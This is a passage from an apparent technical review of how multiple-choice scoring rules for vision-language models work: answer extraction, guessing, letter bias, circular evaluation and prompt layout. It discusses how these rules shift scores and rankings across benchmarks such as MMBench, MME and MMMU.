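The rule can reasonably be defended because a model that guesses when unsure earns about a quarter of a point per guess, so marking unreadable replies wrong puts a model that admits uncertainty at a disadvantage. The random pick removes that disadvantage, but it awards points for answers the model never gave. MME treats the same behaviour much more harshly, giving GPT-4V zero for what were probably refusals to name celebrities.

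### MME-Industry: only the bare letter counts

*MME-Industry* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,050 questions about images from 21 industries, such as steel, textiles and power generation. Each question has four ordinary options and a fifth, E, for no corresponding features in the image. E is never correct, so choosing it counts as a refusal that still follows the required format. The prompt ends by telling the model to output only one letter.

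The program then marks a reply correct only if the complete reply matches the correct letter, so "(B)" and "The answer is B" are always wrong. Yi and colleagues chose this rule because they consider following instructions an essential part of what a benchmark should measure. They also limit replies to 64 tokens, so a model that explains its reasoning first may be cut off before it gives a letter.

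The rule makes low scores hard to interpret. MiniCPM-V 2.6, the smallest model with a published size, scored 18.47% on the Chinese version and 29.04% on the English one, while the other nine models scored at least 52% in Chinese and 62% in English. Yi and colleagues suggest that it struggles with the industrial content in Chinese. But guessing letters at random would score 20% on average, so some of its Chinese replies may have been marked wrong only because of their format. Knowing what share of its replies were not a single letter would help show whether this happened.

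### One wordy reply under the four rules

Take the fruit question again, where the correct option is A, "4 apples and 2 bananas". Three possible replies show how the rules differ:

| Rule | "I can see four apples next to two bananas." | "(A)" | "I'm sorry, I can't help with this image." |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | Correct, because GPT-4 matches it to A | Correct | Wrong (Z) |
| SEED-Bench | Ignores the reply and ranks the options | Same | Same |
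| MMMU | No letter to find, so a 25% chance of a point | Correct | 25% chance of a point |
| MME-Industry | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The model counted the fruit correctly in its wordy reply, but only MMBench's rule reliably gives it the point. SEED-Bench's rule would also select A if the model gives "4 apples and 2 bananas" a higher probability than the other three descriptions, which is likely but not certain because the model worded its reply differently.

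### Is following the format part of the ability?

One argument for a strict rule is that models often have to work with other software. A factory inspection system that expects one letter can't use a paragraph, even a correct one. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which studies language-model benchmarks in English and Korean, also counts a reply as wrong when the program can't extract an answer, on the grounds that such failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language being tested.

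That study also shows that poor extraction rules can easily make a model look weak. The program failed to extract an answer from 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies but only 13.33% of its English ones, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model's ability in Korean was at least partly responsible. When they improved the Korean extraction rules and scored the same replies again, the failure rate fell below 15% for every model, so most of Gemma's Korean replies had contained an answer that the original rules missed.

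A strict rule also mixes the ability to answer correctly with the ability to answer in the expected format, and a model can have one without the other. MMBench's program could read more than 99% of OpenFlamingo v2's replies, but the model was among the worst on the benchmark, scoring 36.7% when asked each question once. VisualGLM scored 39.9% with the program alone, which makes the two models look about equally good. When GPT-4 read the wordy replies, VisualGLM scored 63.1%, and the gap grew from 3 points to 26.

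A benchmark meant to measure how well a model understands pictures should probably use the tolerant score and report the share of badly formatted replies separately. Users can then tell errors in understanding from errors in formatting, which are often easier to fix, for example with a different prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly argues that comparisons should use the same validated extraction rule for all models unless the aim is to measure compliance with the format.

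### What evaluation toolkits do

Many researchers use a shared toolkit instead of writing their own scoring code. The main ones for multimodal models are VLMEvalKit, which includes MMBench's scoring code, and lmms-eval. Each covers about 400 benchmarks. VLMEvalKit can ask a language model to extract the choice, and picks an option at random if repeated attempts fail, according to Hasan and Lwowski. If the user turns the language model off, VLMEvalKit records a fixed placeholder instead of a random option.

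Recent benchmarks often use a similar two-stage design, but they treat unresolved replies differently:

- *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompts affect scores, uses a search pattern and then GPT-4o mini. Replies that neither can resolve count as wrong.
- *VISTA-Bench* (2026) adds a GPT-based extractor to VLMEvalKit because its researchers consider exact matching unreliable for wordy replies. The extractor may not solve the question or fill in a missing answer, and refusals count as wrong.
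- *LEMON* (2026), a benchmark of instructional videos, has patterns for replies such as "(A)" and "the correct answer is D". If a reply begins "I think" and names no option, GPT-4o infers the most probable choice.
- *ABCD* (2026), a study of text-only questions, still picks at random when a model gives no answer.

The share of replies that need the second stage varies widely. In *ABCD*, the first search pattern matched over 95% of replies from most models but only 70–80% from two DeepSeek models. In *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a benchmark of Persian exam questions, the patterns failed on about half of the replies. Some of the benchmark's tests withhold the image, and a model may then reasonably reply that it needs the image.

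Switching toolkits can change a score dramatically. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation*, ran the same models through both toolkits, once with each toolkit's own prompts and once with a uniform prompt that doesn't ask for a particular format. They scored the replies with the toolkit's own rules and with a verifier, a small language model that compares a reply with the reference answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on POPE, which asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, and on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark:

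| Benchmark and scoring | lmms-eval, own prompt | lmms-eval, uniform prompt | VLMEvalKit, own prompt | VLMEvalKit, uniform prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, toolkit's rule | 88.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| POPE, verifier | 88.4 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 87.8 |
| MMStar, toolkit's rule | 62.7 | 47.9 | 62.1 | 61.1 |
| MMStar, verifier | 61.5 | 48.0 | 62.3 | 61.5 |

The zero on POPE is an extraction failure. The verifier scored the same replies at 87.1, so the model had answered most questions correctly in a form that lmms-eval's rule didn't accept. The 15-point drop on MMStar also appears in the verifier's scores, so the replies themselves must have been worse or less complete.

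The verifier's scores are steadier than the toolkits', but not necessarily more accurate. On 1,566 replies with human-checked verdicts, it was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 90.2% for GPT-5.5 and 90.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. With VLMEvalKit's own prompt, its POPE score was also 3.9 points higher than the score from the toolkit's rule, a large difference for questions with only two answers.

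### The same replies, 22 points apart

Lee and colleagues changed both the prompt and the scoring, whereas Hasan and Lwowski isolated the effect of scoring by saving the replies of five small open models and applying different rules to the same text. The largest effect was on MMAD, a benchmark of yes/no questions about defects in industrial parts. When MMAD's program finds no option letter in a reply, it picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, however distant the match. In the published example, it converts "The object is a nail" to "Yes", which happens to be correct.

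Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under this rule and 44.4% under a rule that counts replies without a clear letter as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so their scores were the same under both rules. Pixtral failed to give a letter in 29% of its replies, although the prompt asked for one directly.

To find out which rule was more accurate, a person read 110 of the unclear replies from these two models without knowing the correct answers. The models had committed to an option in only 23% of the replies, and to the correct option in 17%. MMAD's rule marked 72% of the replies correct, and the letters-only rule marked none correct. If the 17% holds for Pixtral alone, its true score was about 49%, so the letters-only rule scored it 5 points too low and MMAD's rule 16 points too high.

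A language model did much better than either rule. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human reader on 127 of 130 replies, including 20 clear ones. It could also answer that the model being graded had chosen nothing or contradicted itself. This supports MMBench's approach, though yes/no replies are easier to read than replies to four-option questions.

A model that always gives a letter can still be hard to score if it gives several. Hasan and Lwowski tested a reasoning model whose replies always contained a letter, and its MMAD score changed by 9.5 points depending on whether the program kept the first matching letter or the last. Of MMAD's thirteen official scripts, eleven keep the last and two keep the first. Yue and colleagues search the whole reply in MMMU but only the text after the last "Answer:" in its successor, MMMU-Pro, and neither paper mentions the difference.

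Jo and colleagues found even larger gaps on MMLU-Pro, a harder text-only test. Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% under a pattern that accepts only a few fixed phrases and 72.1% under the rule built into a popular toolkit. Some of the gap is expected because the researchers wrote several of their patterns for MMLU's four options, and MMLU-Pro has more. But the choice of rule also changed the models' ranking on MMLU itself. In one example, a rule that takes the last single capital letter in the reply matched the unit "C" in an option's text and counted it as option C.

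Extraction doesn't always matter this much. In *SpatialViz-Bench*, a test of mentally rotating and folding objects, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined whether some models do worse when they write out their reasoning. Three models lost 5 to 10 points when they reasoned, and switching between two extraction rules changed these losses by at most 1.2 points. This is limited evidence that extraction doesn't matter, because all three scored 21–24% when they reasoned, about the level of random guessing, and misreading one guess as another barely changes the score.

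Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks publish the share of replies without a clear option, and scores under at least two rules. For Pixtral on MMAD, this would mean reporting the 29% share and the scores of 44.4% and 65.6%. A reasoning model could have a share of zero while its score still depends on which letter the program keeps when a reply contains several candidate answers. Reports should therefore also explain how the program handles such replies, as *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends.

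## Guessing, option order and rules that require consistent answers

Even when a program reads the chosen option correctly, the choice may not reliably show what the model saw in the picture. A model that picks at random gets about 25% of four-option questions right, and some models favour a certain letter when they are unsure. Most remedies test the same knowledge more than once and give the point only if the answers agree.

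### What guessing does to a score

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the four-option questions and picks at random on the rest. Its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75k.

On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing scores 25% on average by guessing, and guessing shrinks the gap between any two models by a quarter. If one model knows 40% of the answers and another knows 60%, they score 55% and 70% on average, so a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 15-point difference in score. Liu and colleagues cite this smaller gap as one reason not to rely on a single attempt.

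Benchmark designers could solve the formula for *k* and publish *k* instead. But this assumes that models guess all four letters equally often, and many don't.

### Favourite letters

A model that favours one letter beats random guessing only if that letter is correct more often than the others. In the earlier example, the model that always replies "A" would score 25% instead of 70% if each letter were correct equally often.

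Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested when such preferences appear. Each of their 63,894 questions shows a picture of something such as a bird or a car and asks which of four descriptions fits it. If the picture shows a blackbird, the wrong options describe things like vehicles or food in an easy question and very similar blackbirds in a hard one. The correct answer appears about equally often under each letter.

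The three open models tested chose fairly evenly among the options on easy questions. On hard bird questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B picked "A" for almost three quarters of its answers, nearly three times as often as A was correct. To find out whether the model favoured the letter or the first place in the list, the researchers printed the options in the order D, C, B, A. LLaVA still favoured "A" when it was at the bottom of the list, so the letter was the cause. Qwen2.5-VL-3B often picked D on hard questions when D came first, so its choices also depended on position. InternVL2.5-8B leaned only slightly towards "A".

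*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) measures the same problem on questions about where objects are. It divides a model's accuracy when the correct answer is in its worst position by its accuracy when the correct answer is in its best position. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and 0.33 means the model is three times as accurate in its best position as in its worst. LLaVA models scored between 0.33 and 0.67 and always did best when the correct answer came first. Two small InternVL models were nearly unbiased with two options but scored as low as 0.56 with three or four, so a test with only two options can miss a bias that appears with more.

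Evidence on newer models comes mainly from text-only tests. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer under the same letter in every MMLU question, repeated this for each of the four letters, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that larger models are less biased, but Qwen3-235B had a gap of 12.1 points, almost twice that of Qwen3-8B. Asking models to think step by step reduced the bias for most of them, and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length before answering was less biased than the standard one. The bias also varied with language, and GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step thinking.

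Researchers can also correct the preference inside the model. Atabuzzaman and colleagues averaged the probabilities a model gave each of the four letters on questions without meaningful content and on a tenth of the real questions. They then subtracted a multiple of this average from the model's raw scores for the letters, using a smaller multiple when the model was confident. They report less bias and higher accuracy on hard questions. With their default settings, the correction changes the odds between two options by a factor of at most about 2.4, so it can change the answer only when the top options have similar probabilities. The method needs access to the model's raw scores, and a benchmark that used it would score a corrected model instead of the one people use.

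### Pairs of questions in MME

MME has two yes/no questions about each image, one with the correct answer "yes" and the other "no". The celebrity questions, for example, ask whether the actor inside a red box has a certain name. Fu and colleagues score each subtask with two percentages, accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly) and accuracy+ (the share of images with both questions answered correctly).

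A model that answers by coin flip has an accuracy of 50% and an accuracy+ of 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. A model that always answers "yes" also has an accuracy of 50%, but its accuracy+ is 0% because it gets the second question about every image wrong. The score for a subtask is the sum of the two percentages, so coin flipping earns 75 of 200 points and always answering "yes" earns 50.

Published results include cases of the second kind, such as PandaGPT's. It scored exactly 50% accuracy and 0% accuracy+ on counting, position, colour, reading text and arithmetic, five subtasks with 130 images in total. The 0% means that it never got both questions about an image right, so to reach 50% accuracy it must have got exactly one right for every image. Unless some replies were unreadable, it must have given the same answer to both questions about each image. A model that guessed yes or no with equal probability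 would have about a one in a billion chance of doing this on just 30 images.

Stronger models made the same kind of mistake. On the 30 position images, LLaVA got 46 of 60 questions right. It answered both questions correctly for 17 images, one for 12 and neither for one. Most of its errors came from giving the same answer, "yes" or "no", to both questions about an image, which accuracy alone would not show.

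Pairing questions doesn't stop scores on small subtasks from being noisy. A coin-flipper adds 0, 0.5 or 2 to the combined score for each image, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.75. On a subtask with 20 images, the standard error is 0.75/√20, or about 17 points on the 200-point scale. The third-best model at reasoning about code, LLaMA-Adapter V2, scored 90 points, less than one standard error above a coin-flipper's expected 75. Only GPT-4V, with 170, and WeMM, with 117.5, did clearly better than chance.

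### What a yes/no question can test

Yes/no questions work well for checking whether a model invents objects. Asking about an object that is not in the picture tests for this error directly, and the answer is easy to score.

Judging whether a statement is correct is easier than producing a correct one. In MME's subtask on translating Chinese text in an image into English, the model only has to say whether a proposed translation is right. It may recognise a wrong translation from a single word and still be unable to translate the sentence. Similarly, a model can reject a wrong name for an actor without knowing the right one. Yes/no questions also can't show how well a model describes a scene or plans a task.

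The difficulty also depends heavily on the false statement. If a picture shows four apples, "Are there forty apples?" is much easier to reject than "Are there five apples?" Random guessing is right 50% of the time on a single yes/no question, compared with 25% on a four-option question. Requiring both answers in a pair to be correct lowers the yes/no rate to 25%, so two yes/no questions protect against random guessing as well as one four-option question does. The advantage of the pair is that a model that always gives the same answer gets no credit.

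### Circular evaluation in MMBench

Circular evaluation, MMBench's rule that a model must be right for every rotation of the options, applies a similar idea to longer lists. Liu and colleagues show how this works with a picture of four apples and the question of how many there are:

| Pass | A | B | C | D | Model's choice | Correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A | A |
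| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D | D |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | B | C |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B | B |

(The figure prints 5 as the last option in pass 3, apparently a misprint, since rotating the list gives 3.) The model's answer is four apples in three passes but one apple in pass 3, so it gets no point. With a single pass and the options in their original order, its answer would have counted as correct.

The program can stop at the first mistake, so better models take more passes to test. A question the model gets right takes all four passes, while a random guesser needs only about 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 ≈ 1.3 per question on average.

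The protection against luck depends on how the model guesses:

- If it picks a new random option in each pass, it succeeds with a probability of (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.4%.
- If it always says "A", it succeeds 0% of the time, because A is correct in only one of the four passes.
- If it guesses "three apples" and finds that option in every pass, it is right in all four passes or in none, so it succeeds 25% of the time.

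Circular evaluation therefore removes lucky guesses that depend on the option letter or change between passes, but not those the model repeats in every pass. For example, one task in *MangaUB* (Ikuta, Wöhler and Aizawa, 2024), a benchmark on Japanese comics, shows three consecutive panels and asks which of three others comes next, with the options "Bottom left", "Bottom middle" and "Bottom right". LLaVA-1.5 always answered "Bottom middle", wherever that option appeared in the list. It got every question with that answer right and scored 33.3%, the best result of the six models.

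Rotation also changes only the order of the options, so other effects of the prompt's layout can remain.

### How much scores fall

Liu and colleagues compared circular evaluation with asking each question once, on the development part of MMBench. The last column of this table estimates how far each score would have fallen if the model had known some answers and picked at random, separately in each pass, on all the other questions:

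| Model | Asked once | Circular evaluation | Fall (points) | Fall expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% | 34.1 | 24.1 |
| VisualGLM-6B | 63.1% | 36.1% | 27.0 | 15.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7% | 62.5% | 11.2 | 9.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.8% | 67.2% | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| CogVLM-Chat-17B | 78.0% | 62.4% | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4V | 85.1% | 74.3% | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 | 5.8 |
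| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 4.7 | 5.2 |

The estimate assumes four options per question. Some MMBench questions have two or three, but the loss per guessed question is similar, at 25 to 30 points out of 100.

OpenFlamingo v2 lost nearly its whole score, so most of its correct answers were probably luck. For the two LLaVA models and InternLM-XComposer2, random guessing alone explains most or all of the fall. The other models lost considerably more than guessing would explain, probably because they had partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options, as in the fruit question, is right half the time when asked once. If it guesses anew in each of the four passes, it gets all four right only (1/2)⁴ ≈ 6% of the time, so circular evaluation gives almost no credit for its partial knowledge.

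### Does a wider gap mean a better measurement?

Liu and colleagues list clearer separation between models as an advantage of circular evaluation. LLaVA-1.5-13B beats the 7B version by 2.1 points when each question is asked once and by 4.7 points under circular evaluation. Removing random guesses explains only part of the wider gap. By the formula above, guessing shrinks gaps by a quarter, so removing it would widen the 2.1-point gap to 2.8. The other 1.9 points suggest that the larger model is also more consistent.

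A wider gap between two models is stronger evidence that one is better only if the gap's standard error grows proportionally less. With about 1,290 questions in the development split, and the two models' results treated as independent samples, the standard error is about 1.7 points when each question is asked once and 1.9 under circular evaluation. The gap rises from 1.2 standard errors to 2.5, so circular evaluation gives stronger evidence for this pair.

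Circular evaluation changes what a benchmark measures, which can change how models rank. CogVLM beats LLaVA-1.5-7B by 4.3 points when each question is asked once, but the two tie under circular evaluation, and InternLM-XComposer2 moves from third place to first. The circular ranking is more valid if the benchmark should reward answers that stay the same when the options are reordered, but this is less clear if the goal is to measure visual understanding, because a model can understand the picture and still pick the wrong letter.

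In an extreme case, GPT-4o scored 2.5% on MangaUB's next-panel task and ranked below LLaVA-1.5, which came first by always giving the same answer. GPT-4o was correct 90.6% of the time when the options appeared as left, middle, right, but only 7.0% of the time when they appeared as middle, right, left. It may have found the right panel but given the letter that would normally go with its position, such as "A" for the leftmost panel, which would fit both figures. Ikuta and colleagues also suspect that the natural order of the positions caused the errors. The problem mostly disappeared when the prompt included each panel's dialogue along with its position, and GPT-4o's score rose to 75.9%. The 2.5% shows that the model handles shuffled positions badly, but it is misleading as a measure of whether it can follow a comic.

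### Majority voting over the rotations

A milder rule uses the same rotations but counts a question as correct if the model chose the right option more often than any other. Ikuta and colleagues added this rule, which they call Ensemble Accuracy, for tasks with more than four options, because circular evaluation becomes stricter as the number of options grows. Under circular evaluation, a model must answer a seven-option question correctly in all seven rotations.

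In a task that requires finding the one panel out of six that matches a label, GPT-4o scored 2.8% under circular evaluation and 50.8% under majority voting. CogVLM's score rose from 0% to 35.0%, while that of LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the most consistent model, rose only from 57.6% to 65.0%. The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. In a task on recognising characters' emotions, LLaVA-NeXT scored higher than LLaVA-1.5 under circular evaluation (41.4% against 39.3%) but lower under majority voting (49.4% against 51.2%).

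Majority voting protects less against guessing than circular evaluation does. If a model picks at random in each of four passes on a four-option question, its most frequent answer is unique in 196 of the 256 possible outcomes. One in four of those answers is correct, so the model scores about 19%, compared with 0.4% under circular evaluation. A model that always says "A" still scores 0%, because it chooses each option's content once and the vote is a tie. A model that guesses once and chooses the same content in every pass still scores 25%.

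Majority voting is therefore better for estimating which answer a model usually gives, and circular evaluation is better for estimating how often a user can rely on its answer. A benchmark that runs every rotation can report both scores without running the model again.

### Linked questions in MMEvalPro

A model that guesses the right answer and repeats it will pass any test that only reorders the options. To catch such guesses, a benchmark has to ask related questions that the model should be able to answer if it wasn't guessing. *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds two questions to each of 2,138 questions from three benchmarks, including MMMU. One tests whether the model sees the relevant part of the picture, and the other whether it has the necessary knowledge. The main score, Genuine Accuracy, is the share of these triplets in which the model answers all three questions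 correctly.

In one example, the bisectors of angles B and C in a triangle meet at a point O. Angle A is 110°, and the model has to calculate angle BOC. GPT-4o correctly answered 145°, using the formula 90° plus half of angle A. On the knowledge question about the relation between the two angles, however, it chose a different formula, 180° minus half of angle A. It also said that the picture contains five triangles, while the reference answer is two.

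The combined rule lowers scores sharply. Averaged over the three sources, GPT-4o scored 64.7% on the original questions and 30.1% on Genuine Accuracy, while graduate students scored 72.7% and 62.9%. Random guessing gives about 2.5% on Genuine Accuracy.

Huang and colleagues read the large fall as a sign that models often reach a correct answer without real understanding. That conclusion depends on whether the added questions are really steps towards the original answer. In the triangle example, the text already contains everything needed to calculate the angle, so a model can solve it without counting triangles. If a question really is a necessary step, people or models who solve the original should do better on it than they do overall. The published results allow a check for the questions about seeing:

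| Source | GPT-4o, all triplets | GPT-4o, original question solved | Students, all triplets | Students, original question solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 63.1% | 63.3% | 80.7% | 93.6% |
| ScienceQA | 77.5% | 77.2% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| MathVista | 57.3% | 53.6% | 94.1% | 95.7% |

On the MMMU questions, the students' results support Huang and colleagues. Students who solved the original question usually saw the relevant detail, while for GPT-4o, solving the question and seeing the detail were unrelated. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the two had little connection even for the students. This may be because 43% of the original ScienceQA questions don't need the picture, according to Huang and colleagues. Answering a question about the picture can't be a necessary step in solving those, so a low Genuine Accuracy partly reflects the need to get three separate questions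 right, rather than lucky guesses on the original one.

### Consistency without answer options

A benchmark with free-form answers can also require consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar versions. Models answer in their own words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether each reply matches a short reference answer or meets a written rule.

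Each model answers every question six times. If *c* of the six replies are correct, the chance that four replies drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. The result is 1 for six correct replies, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. The family's score is the product of these values for its four questions. A model that gets 23 of its 24 replies right therefore scores only 1/3 on that family.

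The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the family score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both, with 97.8% and 92.4%. If its errors were spread randomly over all replies, it would get 16 in a row right only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. It did much better because most of its errors were on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall from a perfect family score to questions that a model failed all six times, and half to questions with mixed results.

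As with circular evaluation, gaps between models grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the family score. The uncertainty in the gap also grew, from about 3.0 points to 8.7, based on combining the two models' published 95% intervals. Because the gap grew about 4.5 times and the margin about three times, the family score separates the two models better, but by less than the growth in the gap alone would imply. The order of the 18 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the two scores. Here the stricter rule mainly shows how far each model is from dependable performance and adds little about which model is better.

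Failing one version of a question is also weaker evidence of inconsistency than changing an answer when the options move. Rotating the options leaves the question's content unchanged, but the versions in a family have different pictures or wording, so one can be harder than the others. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version had 78 wrong replies, and the other three had 11 in total. The researchers tested people only on the first question of each family. Individual raters got 90.8% right, but nobody had to answer repeatedly or solve all four versions, so it isn't known how people would do under the same rule.

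Rare failures that have little to do with seeing also lower scores more under a consistency rule. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, and counting these refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%. A judge's mistakes can also lower scores sharply, since one wrongly rejected reply can reduce a perfect family score to 1/3. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 check the rejected replies, and it marked only 3% of them as possibly correct, or about 0.3% of all replies. The check didn't cover replies the judge accepted, so it doesn't measure how often wrongly accepted answers made a model look consistent.

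## How the layout of options changes multiple-choice scores

Circular evaluation reorders the options but keeps the rest of the prompt fixed, including the option labels, the punctuation beside them and the separators between options. Changing these details doesn't alter what a question means, and a person would hardly notice, but it changes some models' scores by tens of points.

### 48 layouts of the same questions

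In an experiment that first appeared in November 2025, researchers gave seven open models the questions of five multiple-choice datasets in 48 layouts. They combined four sets of labels (A to D, a to d, 1 to 4, I to IV), four ways of marking a label ("A.", "A:", "A)" and "(A)") and three separators between options (a new line, a comma or a semicolon). Here is the fruit question in two of the layouts, both with a new line for each option:

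| Capital letter and dot | Small letter in brackets |
|---|---|
| A. 4 apples and 2 bananas | (a) 4 apples and 2 bananas |
| B. 3 apples and 3 bananas | (b) 3 apples and 3 bananas |
| C. 2 apples and 4 bananas | (c) 2 apples and 4 bananas |
| D. 4 apples and 1 banana | (d) 4 apples and 1 banana |

The models had about 4 to 7 billion parameters each. The researchers turned off random sampling, told the models to reply with only the label, and asked every question once per rotation of its options, which produced about 6.9 million replies. They seem to have scored each rotation separately, so that a model that is right in three passes out of four gets three quarters of a point. Gemma-3's 78.56% on the dataset A-OKVQA is 3,598 of 4,580 rotated questions, and no whole number of the 1,145 original questions gives that percentage. MMBench is stricter and gives no credit for a question if any pass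 is wrong.

The order of the models often changed with the layout. On A-OKVQA, which asks questions about photographs that need some outside knowledge, LLaVA-OneVision came first in one of the two layouts shown above and second-lowest in the other, a difference of nearly 50 points. The top model also changed with the layout on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Qwen2.5-VL came first in every layout on MMBench and V\*Bench and in 47 of the 48 on HRBench-4K, though its lead on MMBench was sometimes only 0.1 points. The order of the models was most stable on HRBench-4K.

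The researchers estimated the average effect of each layout choice with a statistical model that allows for differences between models and datasets. Compared with lowercase letters as labels, capital letters raised scores by about 6 points and digits by about 5. Putting a label in two brackets instead of one lowered scores by about 6 points. Separating options with new lines instead of commas raised scores by about 1 point.

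### Wrong answers or unreadable replies?

The program accepted only an exact match, so "A." or "A)" counted as wrong. The researchers also capped the length of a reply at the number of tokens the longest label needs. A model that started its reply with a bracket would therefore lose the point whatever it meant to choose. They published the share of replies that were valid labels, which makes it possible to separate wrong choices from unreadable ones. These are the A-OKVQA results for the two layouts above, with ranks in brackets:

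| Model | Score with "A." | Score with "(a)" | Valid replies with "(a)" | Score among valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 91.1% (1) | 42.4% (6) | 47.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.0% (2) | 88.0% (1) | 100% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.6% (3) | 44.3% (5) | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| Phi-4 | 82.6% (4) | 82.6% (2) | 100% | 82.6% |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.0% (5) | 78.7% (3) | 96.2% | 81.8% |
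| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.1% (6) | 12.3% (7) | 13.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.6% (7) | 78.1% (4) | 100% | 78.1% |

When LLaVA-OneVision gave a valid label, it was right about as often as before. Most of its 50-point fall comes from replies that the program could not match to any label, much like the zero that one toolkit gave Qwen2.5-Omni on POPE. (The last column may overstate LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, since its few valid replies were perhaps to easy questions.) The researchers conclude that failure to follow the reply format plays only a minor part in the differences between layouts, which may be true on average but not for the largest falls.

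In the same experiment, a correction called PriDe produced results that also support this reading. PriDe compares the probabilities the model gives to the valid labels, after adjusting for its general preference for each one, so it always yields a valid choice. In the "(a)" layout, it raised LLaVA-OneVision from 42.4% to 91.4%, LLaVA-1.5 from 12.3% to 77.1% and Qwen2-VL from 44.3% to 87.2%, all within 2 points of their scores in the "A." layout.

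With Roman numeral labels ("I." to "IV.") and each option on a new line, LLaVA-OneVision scored 59.9% on A-OKVQA, even though 99.4% of its replies were valid labels. Almost all its errors were wrong choices, which a more tolerant program for reading replies wouldn't have fixed.

### What a tokenizer does to "(A)"

The researchers trace part of the effect to the tokenizer, the program that cuts a prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Their explanation has three steps:

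1. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. Most tokenizers cut "A." into "A" and ".", so the model receives the vector for a bare "A".
2. Some tokenizers have a single token for a bracket and the letter after it. They cut "(A)" into two tokens, such as "(A" and ")", and the bare "A" never appears in the input.
3. The model has to reply with the bare "A". It can't copy that token from the prompt, so it must have learned that "(A" and "A" stand for the same option.

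The vectors of a fused token and its bare letter can be very different. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.01 and 0.27 in the four models that lost accuracy when the bare label was missing. On average, Phi-3.5 lost 5 points, Qwen2-VL 18, LLaVA-OneVision 31 and LLaVA-1.5 43. Phi-4 lost nothing, and its similarity was 0.61. Gemma-3 avoids the problem because its tokenizer always keeps the bracket and the label apart. Its A-OKVQA score stayed between 77.1% and 78.7% in all 48 layouts.

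Fusion can't be the whole cause. Qwen2.5-VL uses the same tokenizer as Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, and its fused tokens are also far from the bare letters (0.24), but its score didn't drop. LLaVA-OneVision scored 90.7% with "(A)" and 42.4% with "(a)", although its tokenizer splits each label into two tokens. A model can evidently learn to handle a fused label, and whether it does may depend on its training data. Layout affects Gemma-3 too. On MME-RealWorld-Lite it scored 36.2% in its best layout and 29.7% in its worst, which again used "(a)".

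The researchers tested labels that are rare in multiple-choice questions to see whether familiarity matters. On V\*Bench, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 76.7% with "alpha" to "delta", compared with 79.9% with capital letters and 75.5% with digits. It averaged 60.8% with "key", "desk", "tree" and "sea". Unfamiliar labels therefore work well enough if they have a natural order and no meaning that could distract from the question.

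The last part of the explanation concerns attention heads, the components that weight earlier tokens by relevance. The researchers found four heads in Qwen2.5-VL that focus strongly on the option labels, and measured the gap in weight between the top label and the runner-up. On V\*Bench this gap was 0.65 for small letters, 0.54 for digits and 0.50 for Roman numerals, and across five sets of labels it had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy. Five points from one model are thin evidence, and a correlation can't show whether weak attention causes the errors. Weak attention and errors may both occur because some questions are harder to answer with a certain kind of label.

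### Do ordinary layouts change the ranking?

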